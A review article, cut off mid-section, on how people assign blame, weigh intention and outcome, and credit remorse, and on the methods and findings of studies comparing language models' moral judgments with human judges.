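# How language models assign blame and credit remorse compared with human judges

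## What people weigh when they blame, accept an apology or give a second chance

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text to produce more of it. People ask them who was at fault in a quarrel, whether an apology should count, and whether someone with a bad record deserves another chance. Researchers have given the same cases to models and to people, including online volunteers, jurors and professional judges, and compared the answers. Whether the models are harsher or more lenient depends on which judgment is being compared, because people who read about a wrong make several judgments at once and weigh different facts for each.

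Most of what psychologists know about blame and forgiveness comes from vignettes, short written cases in which researchers change one detail at a time and measure how people's ratings change. Vignettes usually state what the wrongdoer believed and wanted, which observers in real life have to guess.

### Four judgments

People who hear about a bad event can make four kinds of judgment. They can judge the act itself to be wrong. They can judge that a particular person's act caused the harm, which psychologists call a causal judgment. This leaves open whether that person was at fault. They can blame a particular person, holding them at fault for something bad. They can also judge that this person deserves punishment, and how much.

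Everyday words for blame are ambiguous. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, gives the example of people who "blame" the rain for a cancelled picnic and mean only that the rain caused the cancellation. "Responsible" is even more ambiguous. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, leave the word out of their account entirely because other researchers have used it to mean causation, obligation, intention and blame itself.

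People can judge an outcome bad or an act wrong without blaming the person who caused it. If a toddler knocks over a candle and starts a fire, hardly anyone blames the toddler. A lie that spares a friend's feelings may strike people as wrong, yet they don't blame the liar. People will also accept that someone can't explain why an act is wrong, but they expect her to have reasons when she says a man deserves blame. Malle and colleagues argue that communities expect these reasons because blame corrects people by attacking their standing.

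### How people arrive at blame

Those grounds are facts about the person, and Malle and colleagues propose that people look for them in a regular order. Suppose a woman returns to her parked car and finds a long scratch on the door.

1. She notices an event that violates a norm. Cars should not have scratches.
2. She asks about the cause. If a branch fell on the car she may be angry, but she has nobody to blame. If a neighbour's bicycle did it, she goes on.
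3. She asks about intention. Did the neighbour scratch the car on purpose? Her next question depends on the answer.
4. If he did it on purpose, she asks for his reasons. A good reason (he was squeezing past to reach an injured child) brings blame down to little or nothing. A selfish or vengeful one pushes it up. This step is motive attribution, a judgment of why someone acted.
5. If he did not do it on purpose, she asks whether he should have prevented it and whether he could have. Malle and colleagues call these obligation and capacity, and capacity includes being able to foresee the damage as well as being able to avoid it. She blames him only if she thinks, or takes for granted, that he had both.

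To test the order, Malle's group told people about bad events and let them ask whatever they liked before deciding who or what was to blame. People mostly asked about causes first. Once they knew that a person had caused the event, they asked about intention, and once they knew it was intentional, they asked about reasons. Their questions about unintentional events varied more. Many asked whether the person could have prevented the event, but others asked for background or who else had contributed. In another version, the researchers offered people pieces of information and gave them two seconds to take or refuse each one, and they showed the same preferences.

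Another experiment tested how people revise their blame. Participants read that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take for an accident. Some then learned whether Eric could have prevented it. Others learned his reason for doing it, which implied that he did it deliberately. The second group took longer to revise their blame, as one would expect if they had to reconsider whether he meant to do it before weighing his reason.

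These direct tests all come from the laboratory that proposed the theory. Malle and colleagues also concede that direct evidence about obligation is sparse, since most vignettes feature someone who clearly had a duty to take care. The order of judgments is only a default, and people who hear about a school shooting, for example, infer cause, intention and the lack of any good reason all at once.

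Observers may also answer some of these questions before they know the facts, based on a person's reputation for recklessness, professional duty or membership of a rival group. *Mental states* (Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such experiments. In one by the psychologist Mark Alicke, a driver speeds home and causes an accident. People thought him more reckless or selfish when he was hurrying to hide cocaine than when he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present, though he drove in the same way and did the same damage. In another, strong partisans in the United States gave less weight to an excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other party. So a bad record can raise blame for a new act because it is real evidence about what the person intended, or because it may lead the observer to stop looking into the facts.

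### Mental states and outcomes

Malle's account gives the order of the questions but less detail about how much each answer counts. Cushman measured this in experiments and found that it varies with the judgment people are making.

Cushman begins with two friends, Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar and drive home in the snow. Both lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a young girl. In Massachusetts, when Cushman wrote, Hal could expect a $250 fine, and Peter faced two and a half to fifteen years in prison for manslaughter. Their conduct seems equally wrong, yet few people would want to swap or equalise the sentences.

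To pull the ingredients apart, Cushman wrote vignettes such as this one. Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. She either believes or does not believe that the heat will burn her partner's hand; she either wants that or does not; and the partner either suffers a burn or lets go in time. All eight combinations appeared, in eight different settings. Each participant answered one kind of question only, with 160 people for each question. Cushman then worked out how much of the variation in the average ratings came from each ingredient. (Interactions and noise make up the remainder.)

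| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Whether the hand actually burned hardly affected judgments of wrongness, but it accounted for about a fifth of judgments of blame and punishment. Blame depends on the outcome as well as the person's state of mind, and belief is still the largest single factor in every row.

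Cushman proposes that people assign blame through two processes. In one, they start from the act and examine the mind behind it, and in the other, they start from the harm and look for whoever caused it. He tested this with a story in which Jenny tries to burn her partner and fails, but the partner then picks up a different piece of hot metal and burns herself. As this account predicts, people blamed Jenny less than when nobody was harmed, though their ratings of how wrongly she acted dropped only slightly. If blame came from one combined calculation, the partner's injury should have made no difference. On Cushman's reading, the injury prompts people to look for its cause, and they blame Jenny less because they find that she didn't cause it.

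Later work supports the result for wrongness. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave 513 Americans a story about a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Whether the one who spread it knew of the danger clearly affected how wrong people found the act, while whether anyone fell ill had an effect roughly a tenth as large. The evidence is more mixed on whether outcomes affect punishment and blame more than wrongness, and it is stronger for punishment than for blame. In *The behavioral and neural basis of empathic blame*, Patil, Calò and colleagues (2017) twice found that outcomes affected judgments of punishment more than judgments of wrongness. But when they asked 49 people in Italy how acceptable an act was and how much blame the person deserved, outcomes affected both answers to about the same degree.

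Malle and colleagues make a different objection, that Cushman's scheme does not explain why some unintentional harms attract a lot of blame and others almost none, or distinguish deliberate acts done for a good reason from those done without one. Both criticisms seem right, but the questions about obligation, capacity and reasons can fill these gaps, so the two accounts are compatible.

### Grace and the white powder

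The best-known set of vignettes in this field varies what a person means to do and what happens, without treating desire as a separate factor. *How We Read People's Moral Minds* (Young, 2011) describes a version in which Grace and a co-worker are touring a chemical factory. Grace makes coffee for them both and spoons some white powder from a container by the machine into her co-worker's cup. In some cases she reads on the label that the powder is sugar, and in others that it is toxic. The label may be wrong.

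The table shows how permissible two groups of people found the four resulting cases, on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible). One group was the 32 healthy men in the comparison group of *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* (Kronbichler, Stelzig-Schöler and colleagues, 2021). The other was 25 prisoners without psychopathy in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (Young, Koenigs and colleagues, 2012). The figures are averages over a set of stories built like Grace's.

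| Case | Grace thinks it is | It really is | Co-worker | Men in Austria | Prisoners in Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No harm | sugar | sugar | is fine | 6.20 | 6.02 |
| Accident | sugar | poison | dies | 4.43 | 3.84 |
| Failed attempt | poison | sugar | is fine | 2.21 | 2.41 |
| Intended harm | poison | poison | dies | 1.17 | 1.40 |

Both groups rank the cases in the same order, and both rate the failed attempt, in which nobody is harmed, much worse than the accident, in which someone dies. Among the Austrian men, Grace's rating drops by 3.3 to 4.0 points, depending on the outcome, when her intent changes from innocent to murderous. It drops by 1.0 to 1.8 points when her co-worker dies instead of living. These are ratings of permissibility, the kind of judgment that outcomes influence least, so ratings of punishment would probably show a larger gap between the harmless cases and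 the deadly ones.

In the top two rows, Grace intends, believes and does the same things, and only what somebody else put in the jar differs. Yet her rating is nearly two points lower in the accident, or slightly more than two among the prisoners. Philosophers call this moral luck, because a person's moral standing seems to depend on something she couldn't control. It is puzzling because most people, if asked, say luck shouldn't count. When participants see a lucky and an unlucky wrongdoer side by side, the large majority say the two deserve equal blame, though the outcome still affects punishment more than it affects the other judgments. Luck affects blame mainly when each person reads only one version, so anyone comparing two sets of judges needs to know whether each set saw the cases singly or in pairs.

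People may blame someone who causes harm by accident largely because they think the person was careless. Young and her colleagues wrote a version with an "extra-lucky" Grace, who mistakes poison for sugar and stirs it into a co-worker's coffee, but the co-worker forgets to drink it and nobody is harmed. People still judged her more like the Grace who kills by accident than like the Grace who serves real sugar. They faulted her mostly for being mistaken, and tended to find the mistake somewhat unjustified, as if she ought to have checked. Perceived negligence also had a substantial influence on judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment in Nobes and Panagiotaki's stories about a suspected intruder. These findings fit the last step of Malle's account.

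In the second of those experiments, with 241 participants, harm to the intruder also raised punishment directly, beyond what perceived negligence explained. Empathy for the victim may be part of the reason. Patil and colleagues found in four studies that people who reported more empathy, or who thought the victim had suffered more, condemned accidents more severely, though the link was weak in three of the four (correlations of 0.13 to 0.18). Psychopathic prisoners, whom researchers generally find less responsive to other people's pain, rated accidents more leniently than the other prisoners in Young and colleagues' study (an average of 4.63 versus 3.84). The two groups hardly differed on the other three cases. The study included only 20 psychopaths, so this is suggestive at best, but it does show that more lenient ratings of accidents need not come from a better grasp of intentions.

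### The chairman and the merry-go-round

People use facts about cause and intention to reach a moral verdict, but two well-known findings suggest that the verdict also affects how they judge cause and intention.

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published a pair of stories about the chairman of a company. In the first, an employee tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care about the environment and just wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. Most people say the chairman harmed it intentionally. In the second story, the programme will help the environment instead. The chairman gives the same answer and the environment benefits, but most people say he didn't help it intentionally.

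This is the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect. The chairman's attitude is identical in both stories: he foresees the side effect and doesn't care. Cushman says that people treat foresight as enough for intention when the act is blameworthy but not when it is praiseworthy. Researchers disagree about what this means. *Blaming Mindreaders* describes a "theory of mind" view, on which people call an act intentional mainly to explain and predict behaviour. On the rival view, they do so to evaluate behaviour, and some who hold this view think that people decide on blame first and then adjust their view of the intention. If they are right, the third step in Malle's sequence is less independent of the final verdict than it looks. But Kupfer and colleagues point out a limit to the idea that bad outcomes simply drive condemnation. If they did, outcomes should affect judgments of wrongness as much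 as blame, and in Cushman's data they don't.

Similarly, when people judge what caused an outcome, they often pick out the person who broke a rule as *the* cause. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a merry-go-round horse that can carry only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks under their joint weight. It would have held either child alone, but when asked whether Billy caused it to break, people tend to say yes.

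One explanation is that a surprising or improper event prompts people to imagine how things might have gone otherwise. They imagine Billy staying off, as he should have, and the horse surviving. Hardly anyone imagines Suzy getting down. As in the chairman's case, people may instead already hold Billy at fault and let the causal judgment follow. But Nie and colleagues list merely unusual events, as well as broken rules, among the things that affect causal judgments. A freak gust of wind breaks no rule and nobody resents it, so the explanation from imagined alternatives is probably at least partly right.

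### After the act: apology, remorse, forgiveness, redemption

Suppose the co-worker in the failed attempt learns what Grace tried to do. Malle's steps help to sort Grace's possible answers. She can deny that she touched the cup (cause), say that she misread the label (intention), or claim that the co-worker was about to poison *her* (reasons). Or she can apologise, which means disputing none of these points.

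In an apology, the wrongdoer publicly admits what she did, accepts that it was wrong and that the fault is hers, and usually says that she is sorry and offers to make amends. Voiklis and Malle count apology, along with blame, praise and reconciliation, among the social practices communities use to enforce their norms. An apology for an accident doesn't have to include all of these elements. Grace may say how sorry she is for her co-worker's death without accepting that she was at fault.

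Remorse is the distress of someone who has done wrong, felt *because* it was wrong. A press office can issue an apology that nobody feels, and a person can feel remorse for years without expressing it. Remorse also differs from regret about consequences, such as an embezzler's distress at being caught rather than at harming his victims.

People can't observe remorse directly, so they infer it from words and conduct. The inference is unreliable because someone who feels nothing gains as much from appearing remorseful as someone who feels a great deal, and remorseful words are easy to say. Observers can look at whether the apology came before or after discovery, whether it names the actual wrong, whether the person gave anything up to repair the damage, and what they did next. Each of these signs can mislead. So can demeanor, since a flat voice may come from shock and tears from fear of prison.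 Kupfer and colleagues note that signs of a mental state are often subtler and more ambiguous in real cases than in the usual experimental stories. If a vignette states that Grace "feels deep remorse", readers don't have to work out whether she does, which is the hardest part of an observer's task.

To credit remorse is to lower blame or punishment because the wrongdoer appears remorseful. It is not obvious why people should do this, since remorse comes after the act and doesn't change who caused the harm, whether she meant to, or why. Remorse may be evidence about the past. Grace's horror at the sight of the body, for example, makes it more believable that she thought the powder was sugar. Remorse may also be evidence about the future. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that punishment serves to deter later harm and that judgments of character serve to predict behaviour. If so, remorse should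 affect punishment and judgments of character more than it affects how wrong people judge the act to be. People often punish less when they believe the remorse, though by no means always.

Brink and Nelkin (2022), in *The Nature and Significance of Blame*, describe forgiveness as forswearing blame, or waiving the right to blame. This differs from accepting an excuse, which shows that blame was never appropriate, whereas someone who forgives still thinks the wrongdoer was at fault but stops holding it against her. Psychologists are not always so strict. Young, for example, writes of "forgiveness" for accidents, where "excusing" would be more exact. Brink and Nelkin also observe that a person can deserve blame that a particular critic should not deliver, for instance because the critic is guilty of the same thing.

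Redemption takes longer, and means regaining moral standing through later conduct, by stopping the wrongdoing, repairing the harm and keeping a clean record. The victim's forgiveness is neither required nor enough, since a victim can forgive someone whom nobody yet has reason to trust. Perceived motives also matter. In the research that Kupfer and colleagues review, people praise a good deed more when they attribute it to a real wish to help than when they attribute it to self-interest or outside pressure. By the same reasoning, two years without reoffending should count for less if a probation officer was supervising. Separate experiments examine how people combine good and bad deeds into a single verdict.

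A content moderator reading a banned user's appeal has to decide whether the user meant to hurt anyone, whether the apology expresses remorse or only a wish to get the account back, and whether the user will do it again. An employer considering an applicant with a criminal record faces the same questions about an older act, usually with more evidence of how the person has behaved since. Both tend to work quickly and from a few lines of text. Kupfer and colleagues report that people judging under time pressure give more weight to the outcome and less to what the person intended.

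## How a model's judgment is compared with a human one

A language model can judge a banned user's appeal more harshly than a group of people in several ways. It may give a higher average rating for blame. It may have a lower threshold, and condemn people for minor offences that human judges let pass. It may choose a heavier penalty, such as a permanent ban where people would suspend the user for a month, even though both blame the user equally. Or it may weigh one factor differently. A model that gave less weight to outcomes would be more lenient than people towards Grace when her co-worker dies, and about as severe when the co-worker lives.

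### Correlation, mean difference and spread

Most comparisons start from ratings and use three statistics. The mean difference is the model's average rating minus the human average. Spread is how far ratings typically lie from their average, and researchers usually report it as a standard deviation. Correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 to 1, and 1 means all the points lie exactly on a rising line.

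In this invented example, people and two models rate five offences for blame on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Five offences, mildest first | Average | Standard deviation | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 1.41 | |
| First model | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Second model | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 4 | 0.14 | 1 |

Both models' ratings correlate perfectly with people's, but the first model is one point harsher on every offence. The second has the same average rating as people but gives all the offences similar ratings, so it is 1.8 points harsher than people on the mildest offence and 1.8 points more lenient on the most serious.

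To calculate a correlation, one first subtracts from each rating the average of its own set. The human ratings become −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and so do the first model's, because the subtraction removes its extra point of harshness. The second model's ratings become −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. One then multiplies each human number by the model's number for the same offence, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of (the sum of the squared human numbers × the sum of the squared model numbers). For the second model this is 1 ÷ √(10 × 0.1), which is 1, because the division removes the difference in spread. So a correlation leaves out the two things one would most want to know about a model's harshness, which are its average level and how much it varies from one offence to another.

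A line fitted to a model's ratings against human ratings shows differences in level and spread that a correlation leaves out. If one model's rating is always 1 plus the human rating, and another's is always 3.6 plus a tenth of the human rating, both correlate perfectly with the human ratings. But the first model rates every case one point higher than people do, and the second model's ratings vary only a tenth as much as theirs. *StereoTales* (2026), which compares how harmful 23 models and a group of people find various stereotypes, reports both the fitted line and the correlation (between .46 and .59) for each model.

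Whether the second model is harsher or more lenient than people also depends on where a platform sets its cut-off for a ban. If the platform bans anyone who scores 5 or more, people's scores would get two of the five offenders banned, the first model's three and the second model's none. If it lowers the cut-off to 3.5, people's scores would get three banned and the second model's all five.

### High correlations, different ratings

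The best-known result comes from *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which found that moral ratings by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, correlated with average human ratings at .95. The researchers took 464 short scenarios from five published papers, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. They gave the model 16 other scenarios as examples, then asked it to rate all 464 from very immoral to very moral. They called the result "just one anecdote" and listed exceptions. For example, GPT-3.5 rated killing enemies in war more harshly than people did, and its ratings did not reflect their disapproval of coaches who root for the opposing team.

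A correlation of .95 means GPT-3.5 put the scenarios in nearly the same order as people did. But when scenarios range from rescues to cruelty, a model can achieve most of that agreement just by telling good acts from bad ones.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the average ratings that 940 people gave to 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with ratings from GPT-4o and the version of GPT-3.5 that Dillion's group had used. The correlations were again nearly perfect. Yet according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the models' ratings differed clearly from the human ones in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate bad acts as worse than people did, and good and neutral acts as better. They also gave fewer different scores. One model used only nine and the other 16, while the human averages took 57 different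 values. Part of that gap may be arithmetic, since averages over many people can fall between the points of a scale, but this can't explain why the models rated bad acts as worse.

These models judged wrongdoing more harshly and good conduct more generously than humans did, so the differences would partly cancel out if averaged over all 60 situations. A comparison of blame has to use only the bad acts.

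*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to make that comparison. In the study, 374 Americans rated either 30 of Dillion's scenarios or reworded versions of them, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions ten times each, again after seeing examples. On the original wording, each model's ratings correlated with people's at .97 or higher.

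GPT-4o-mini reached .99, and it was harsher than people on all 14 bad acts, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. It put every one of them between −3.5 and −4, whereas the human averages ran from −2.0 to −3.5. Within those 14 acts, the published averages correlate at only about .56. Most of the .99 therefore comes from the gap between good and bad acts, and GPT-4o-mini was much less good at ranking one wrong against another, which is what a judge or a moderator has to do. (Fourteen acts are too few to fix the figure precisely.)

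*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) also reports model ratings that are both harsh on average and narrowly spread. In two of the three versions of a story, people rated a character about 3.5 out of 7, averaged over qualities such as fairness and intelligence. The ratings from Claude and GPT-4o clustered near the bottom of the scale.

Schröder and colleagues reworded the text by changing a few letters or words, which changed its meaning. Each cell below gives the average rating before and after the rewording.

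| Original → reworded | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted ones | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |

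Over all 30 items, people's average ratings changed by 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. Correlations between the models' ratings and people's fell to between .46 and .64. Even Centaur's ratings changed by 1.25 points, hardly more than those of the ordinary Llama, although Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama model fine-tuned on about ten million responses from psychology experiments. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning.

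That conclusion may be too broad to draw from four models, two of which adjusted much more than the others. Some of the reworded items are also very strange, such as one about an elderly mosquito and a lift, and people disagreed about them more than about the originals. Still, GPT-4o-mini rated the marathon runner almost four points below zero for running a race. The model probably treated the sentence as the familiar one about cheating. If so, the harsh rating came from getting the facts wrong rather than from a strict view of running, and any claim about a model's harshness has to allow for such errors.

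### Which people?

Researchers also choose which people to compare a model with, and that choice can change the result. A model that rated Grace's fatal accident 4.1 for permissibility would be harsher than the Austrian men (4.43) and more lenient than the Wisconsin prisoners (3.84).

Online volunteers are the most common baseline, because they are cheap and researchers can give them exactly the text that the model receives. But they have little at stake and usually no experience of punishing anyone. AI-written answers also increasingly contaminate data from recruitment sites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific, according to *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026). If some participants paste in a chatbot's answers, the human average shifts towards the models' and real differences look smaller than they are.

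Users of the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole judge real quarrels, but they choose which ones to comment on and hear only the narrator's side. Professional judges know the law and the usual sentence for an offence, and may give weight to things that lay people ignore. A model could easily be harsher than one of these groups and more lenient than another. The right group to compare it with depends on how the model will be used. For example, if a platform wants to replace its moderators with a model, the useful comparison is with those moderators.

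Small panels of human judges pose another difficulty. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), three annotators from a pool of five judged each case, and all five shared a broadly Central European background. The paper warns that a majority label can hide a minority's reasons, and that a model can agree with the label for quite different moral reasons.

The average judgment in even a large sample may describe few of its members. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers assessed chatbot responses. OpenAI's o3 model agreed with the average human score better (.583, where 1 is perfect agreement) than individual workers agreed with the average of the others (.320). A model can therefore be closer to the average than most people are, which matters when researchers treat closeness to the average judge as accuracy.

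### Repeated runs and personas

A model usually picks its words partly by chance, so researchers ask it the same question many times to see how its answers vary. Getting 200 answers from one model is not equivalent to surveying 200 people, because a model "can act as only a single participant", as Dillion and colleagues put it. Wu and Dreher (2026) make the same point about repeated samples from one system in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, a study of how models judge whistleblowers.

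In Schröder and colleagues' data, the standard deviation for the 14 bad acts was between 1.6 and 2.4 points among people, but never above 0.21 across ten runs of GPT-4o-mini. More runs give a more precise estimate of what that model does with that prompt, but no information about other models or prompts. If researchers enter the runs into a statistical test as though they were people, even a trivial difference will come out as highly significant.

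Models also tend to hesitate less than people do over cases that divide human judges. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people scored 0.6 on one measure of hesitation, while the Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored 0.2 or less.

Some researchers try to reproduce the variety of human answers by giving the model personas, or short descriptions of characters to play. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 personas and a questionnaire about moral values with a scale from 0 to 5. The standard deviation of ratings between personas was roughly 0.7 to 1 point. When the same persona answered the same question again, the standard deviation was about 0.3 for the least stable models and 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Wu and Dreher's personas gave only an age, a gender and whether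 the person was a student, and they made little difference. An age gap of nearly 16 years changed ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale. Vivid characters seem to change a model's answers more than bare demographics do, but neither study shows that the answers vary as real people's do.

### The form of the question

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in many equivalent forms, for a total of 1.35 million trials. The models often failed to reverse their answer when the question changed from "do you approve?" to "do you oppose?". With extended reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was strongly biased towards the word "no" and the last option listed, with a combined effect of 0.91 out of a possible 1. The dilemmas concern what someone should do rather than who is at fault, but a model with the same bias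 towards "no" would seem lenient when asked "Is he to blame?" and harsh when asked "Is he innocent?".

Rating scales did better. Huang found that equivalent scales gave similar results, which agreed well with decisions the models stated in their own words (a median correlation of .87). But free text is only comparable if the model is told to decide. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models stories from r/AmItheAsshole. When the models had to pick a verdict first and then explain it, they blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases. When they received only the story, that fell to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies contained no verdict. Most published tests resemble the verdict-first condition, although most people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel give it only the story, without instructions.

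*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) points out that human moral judgments, like those of models, shift with the order and wording of questions. A fair comparison therefore gives people and models the same questions, with the same variations in order and wording.

Finally, published tests often use models that their developers have already replaced. Grizzard's group published results for a version of GPT-3.5 in 2025, and *A moral Turing test*, which examines whether people can recognise and agree with a model's moral judgments, also uses GPT-3.5. These numbers can't be carried over to current models. The measurement problems have persisted, however. Huang found that the form of the question had some effect in every configuration tested, and newer models were not reliably less affected.

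### Questions to ask of a claimed difference

- Is the model harsher in its ratings, its threshold, its penalties or the weight it gives to one factor?
- Does the difference hold for mild and grave offences alike, and do the figures leave out good and neutral acts?
- Who were the people, and how much did they disagree among themselves?
- Did the people and the model read the same text and answer in the same form, and does the result survive a rewording?
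- Does the sample size count people, cases and models, or repeated runs of one model?
- Which version of the model did the researchers test, and with what persona or instructions?

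## Experiments on intention, motive and causation

Researchers have given language models many of the vignettes that psychologists first tested on people. Much of this work used models from 2023 and 2024 that their developers have since replaced, so its figures are out of date. But it remains the most detailed record of which facts change a model's judgment, and newer studies have found some of the same differences between models and people.

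### Early replications, 2023 and 2024

Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight experiments with four leading models of the time: GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. For most experiments they asked each model 100 times, discarded answers in the wrong form, and compared the rest with human participants' answers.

One of the eight was Knobe's story about a chairman whose profitable programme harms or helps the environment as a side effect. In Knobe's original experiment, 82% of people said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% said that he helped it intentionally. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini Pro said "intentionally" every time in the harm story and never in the help story. Llama 2 showed a weaker difference. The first three models therefore showed the human tendency in an extreme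 form, with none of the disagreement found among people. Almeida and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, a term from earlier research on GPT-3. It means that a model answers a debatable question uniformly, as if the question had one correct answer.

On a scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 also tended to blame the harmful chairman more than people did, and to praise the helpful one more. Only Claude 2.1's ratings differed less between the two stories than people's did. The models' blame ratings for the harmful chairman varied less than people's, with an average standard deviation of 0.30, compared with 1.32 among people.

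GPT-4 was also stricter about lying. In one story, a woman is recovering from a heart attack and any agitation would kill her. She asks her sister whether her son is well, and the sister knows he has just broken his leg. Most people said the sister was morally required to deceive her. In this story and two others where deception seemed obligatory, GPT-4 chose that answer less often than people did. Almeida and colleagues suspect that OpenAI deliberately steered the model away from endorsing deception, but they had no data to test this.

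The models matched people much less well on causation. In one of the stories, a boss tells Suzy to arrive at exactly nine o'clock and forbids Billy to come in at all that morning. Both arrive at nine, and a motion detector goes off. The story has two versions:

- In the first, the detector goes off only if more than one person is in the room. If Billy had obeyed, nothing would have happened. People agree more strongly that he caused the alarm than they do when he had permission to be there.
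- In the second, one person is enough, so Suzy would have set off the alarm without him. People then consider Billy *less* of a cause if he broke the rule than if he had permission.

Both results fit the idea that people imagine Billy staying away, as with the merry-go-round. All four models showed the same pattern as people in the first version. In the second, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated Billy as more of a cause when he broke the rule. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned towards the human pattern, but their results are too uncertain to rule out no effect. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro seem to have linked rule-breaking with causation even where it made no difference to the outcome. A judge that did this would be harsh towards rule-breakers in particular, because it would hold them responsible for harm that would have happened anyway.

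Nie and colleagues looked for differences of this kind across a much larger set of stories. They took 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 published papers, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers from people for each. They counted a story as ambiguous if between 40% and 60% of the answers were yes. GPT-4 agreed with people more often than any other model, but only on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the dilemmas.

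Those percentages make GPT-4 look worse than it was. People were split on 29 of the 62 dilemmas, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47%. GPT-4 did fairly well on the dilemmas where people had a clear view. Given one that most people called permissible and one that most didn't, it would rank the first above the second about 74% of the time.

Nie and colleagues measured how much each feature of a story mattered by comparing the average answer for stories that had it with the average for stories that didn't. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal, and the effect was even larger for one version of GPT-3.5. That version and ChatGPT tended to pick out events that were merely unusual, while people, GPT-4 and the first Claude tended to pick out events that broke a rule. In the dilemmas, people were more willing to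 accept a harm that was a side effect than one that was necessary to achieve the good result, but none of the models showed a clear preference. People also objected more when someone had to use physical force, such as pushing a person, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 shared this tendency.

Some of these differences might exist only because the models misread the stories. To check, Nie and colleagues asked four models to explain some of the answers that differed from the human majority's. The smallest model misstated the story in 8 of 10 causal cases. GPT-4 didn't misstate it in any of its 20 cases, so its disagreements with people probably came from how it weighed the facts. On the dilemmas, the larger models seemed to apply the same principle whatever the circumstances, and usually preferred not to intervene. Short instructions could also change the answers. Adding the sentence "James is a consequentialist"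 to the prompt raised an older GPT-3.5 model's agreement with people on the dilemmas by eight percentage points.

The stories in this collection differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether a given feature causes a difference in judgments. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) had more control because it used a template that varied three features, with GPT-4 filling in the details. In one story, an architect called Noor can renovate a park, which will deprive residents of it for a while. The loss is either a means to the improvement or a side effect of it, and is either avoidable or inevitable because the city has ordered construction anyway. Noor either renovates the park herself or fails to stop a colleague from doing so.

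A hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 rated 80 of these items for how permissible the conduct was and whether the person intended the harm. Both the people and the models found harm less permissible, and more intentional, when it was avoidable and when it was a means. Whether Noor acted or let someone else act made no clear difference. The effects on people's ratings were small, at 0.24 of a scale point for avoidable harm and 0.09 for harm as a means, perhaps because all the harms were mild and readers may have assumed that somebody else would renovate the park if Noor didn't.

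This conflicts with the earlier finding that models ignore the difference between a means and a side effect, possibly because the new stories used the words "as a means to", so a model didn't have to work out the structure. GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell the two apart when it was writing the stories, so the researchers had to generate each kind separately.

The models' ratings of intention were less informative than their ratings of permissibility. When asked whether someone had intended the harm, the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating on the scale. This could reflect caution about inferring intentions or a preference for innocent explanations, and either could make a model more lenient.

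### Blame when a team fails

A person who tried as hard as possible and failed has a better excuse than one who barely tried. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models take this into account.

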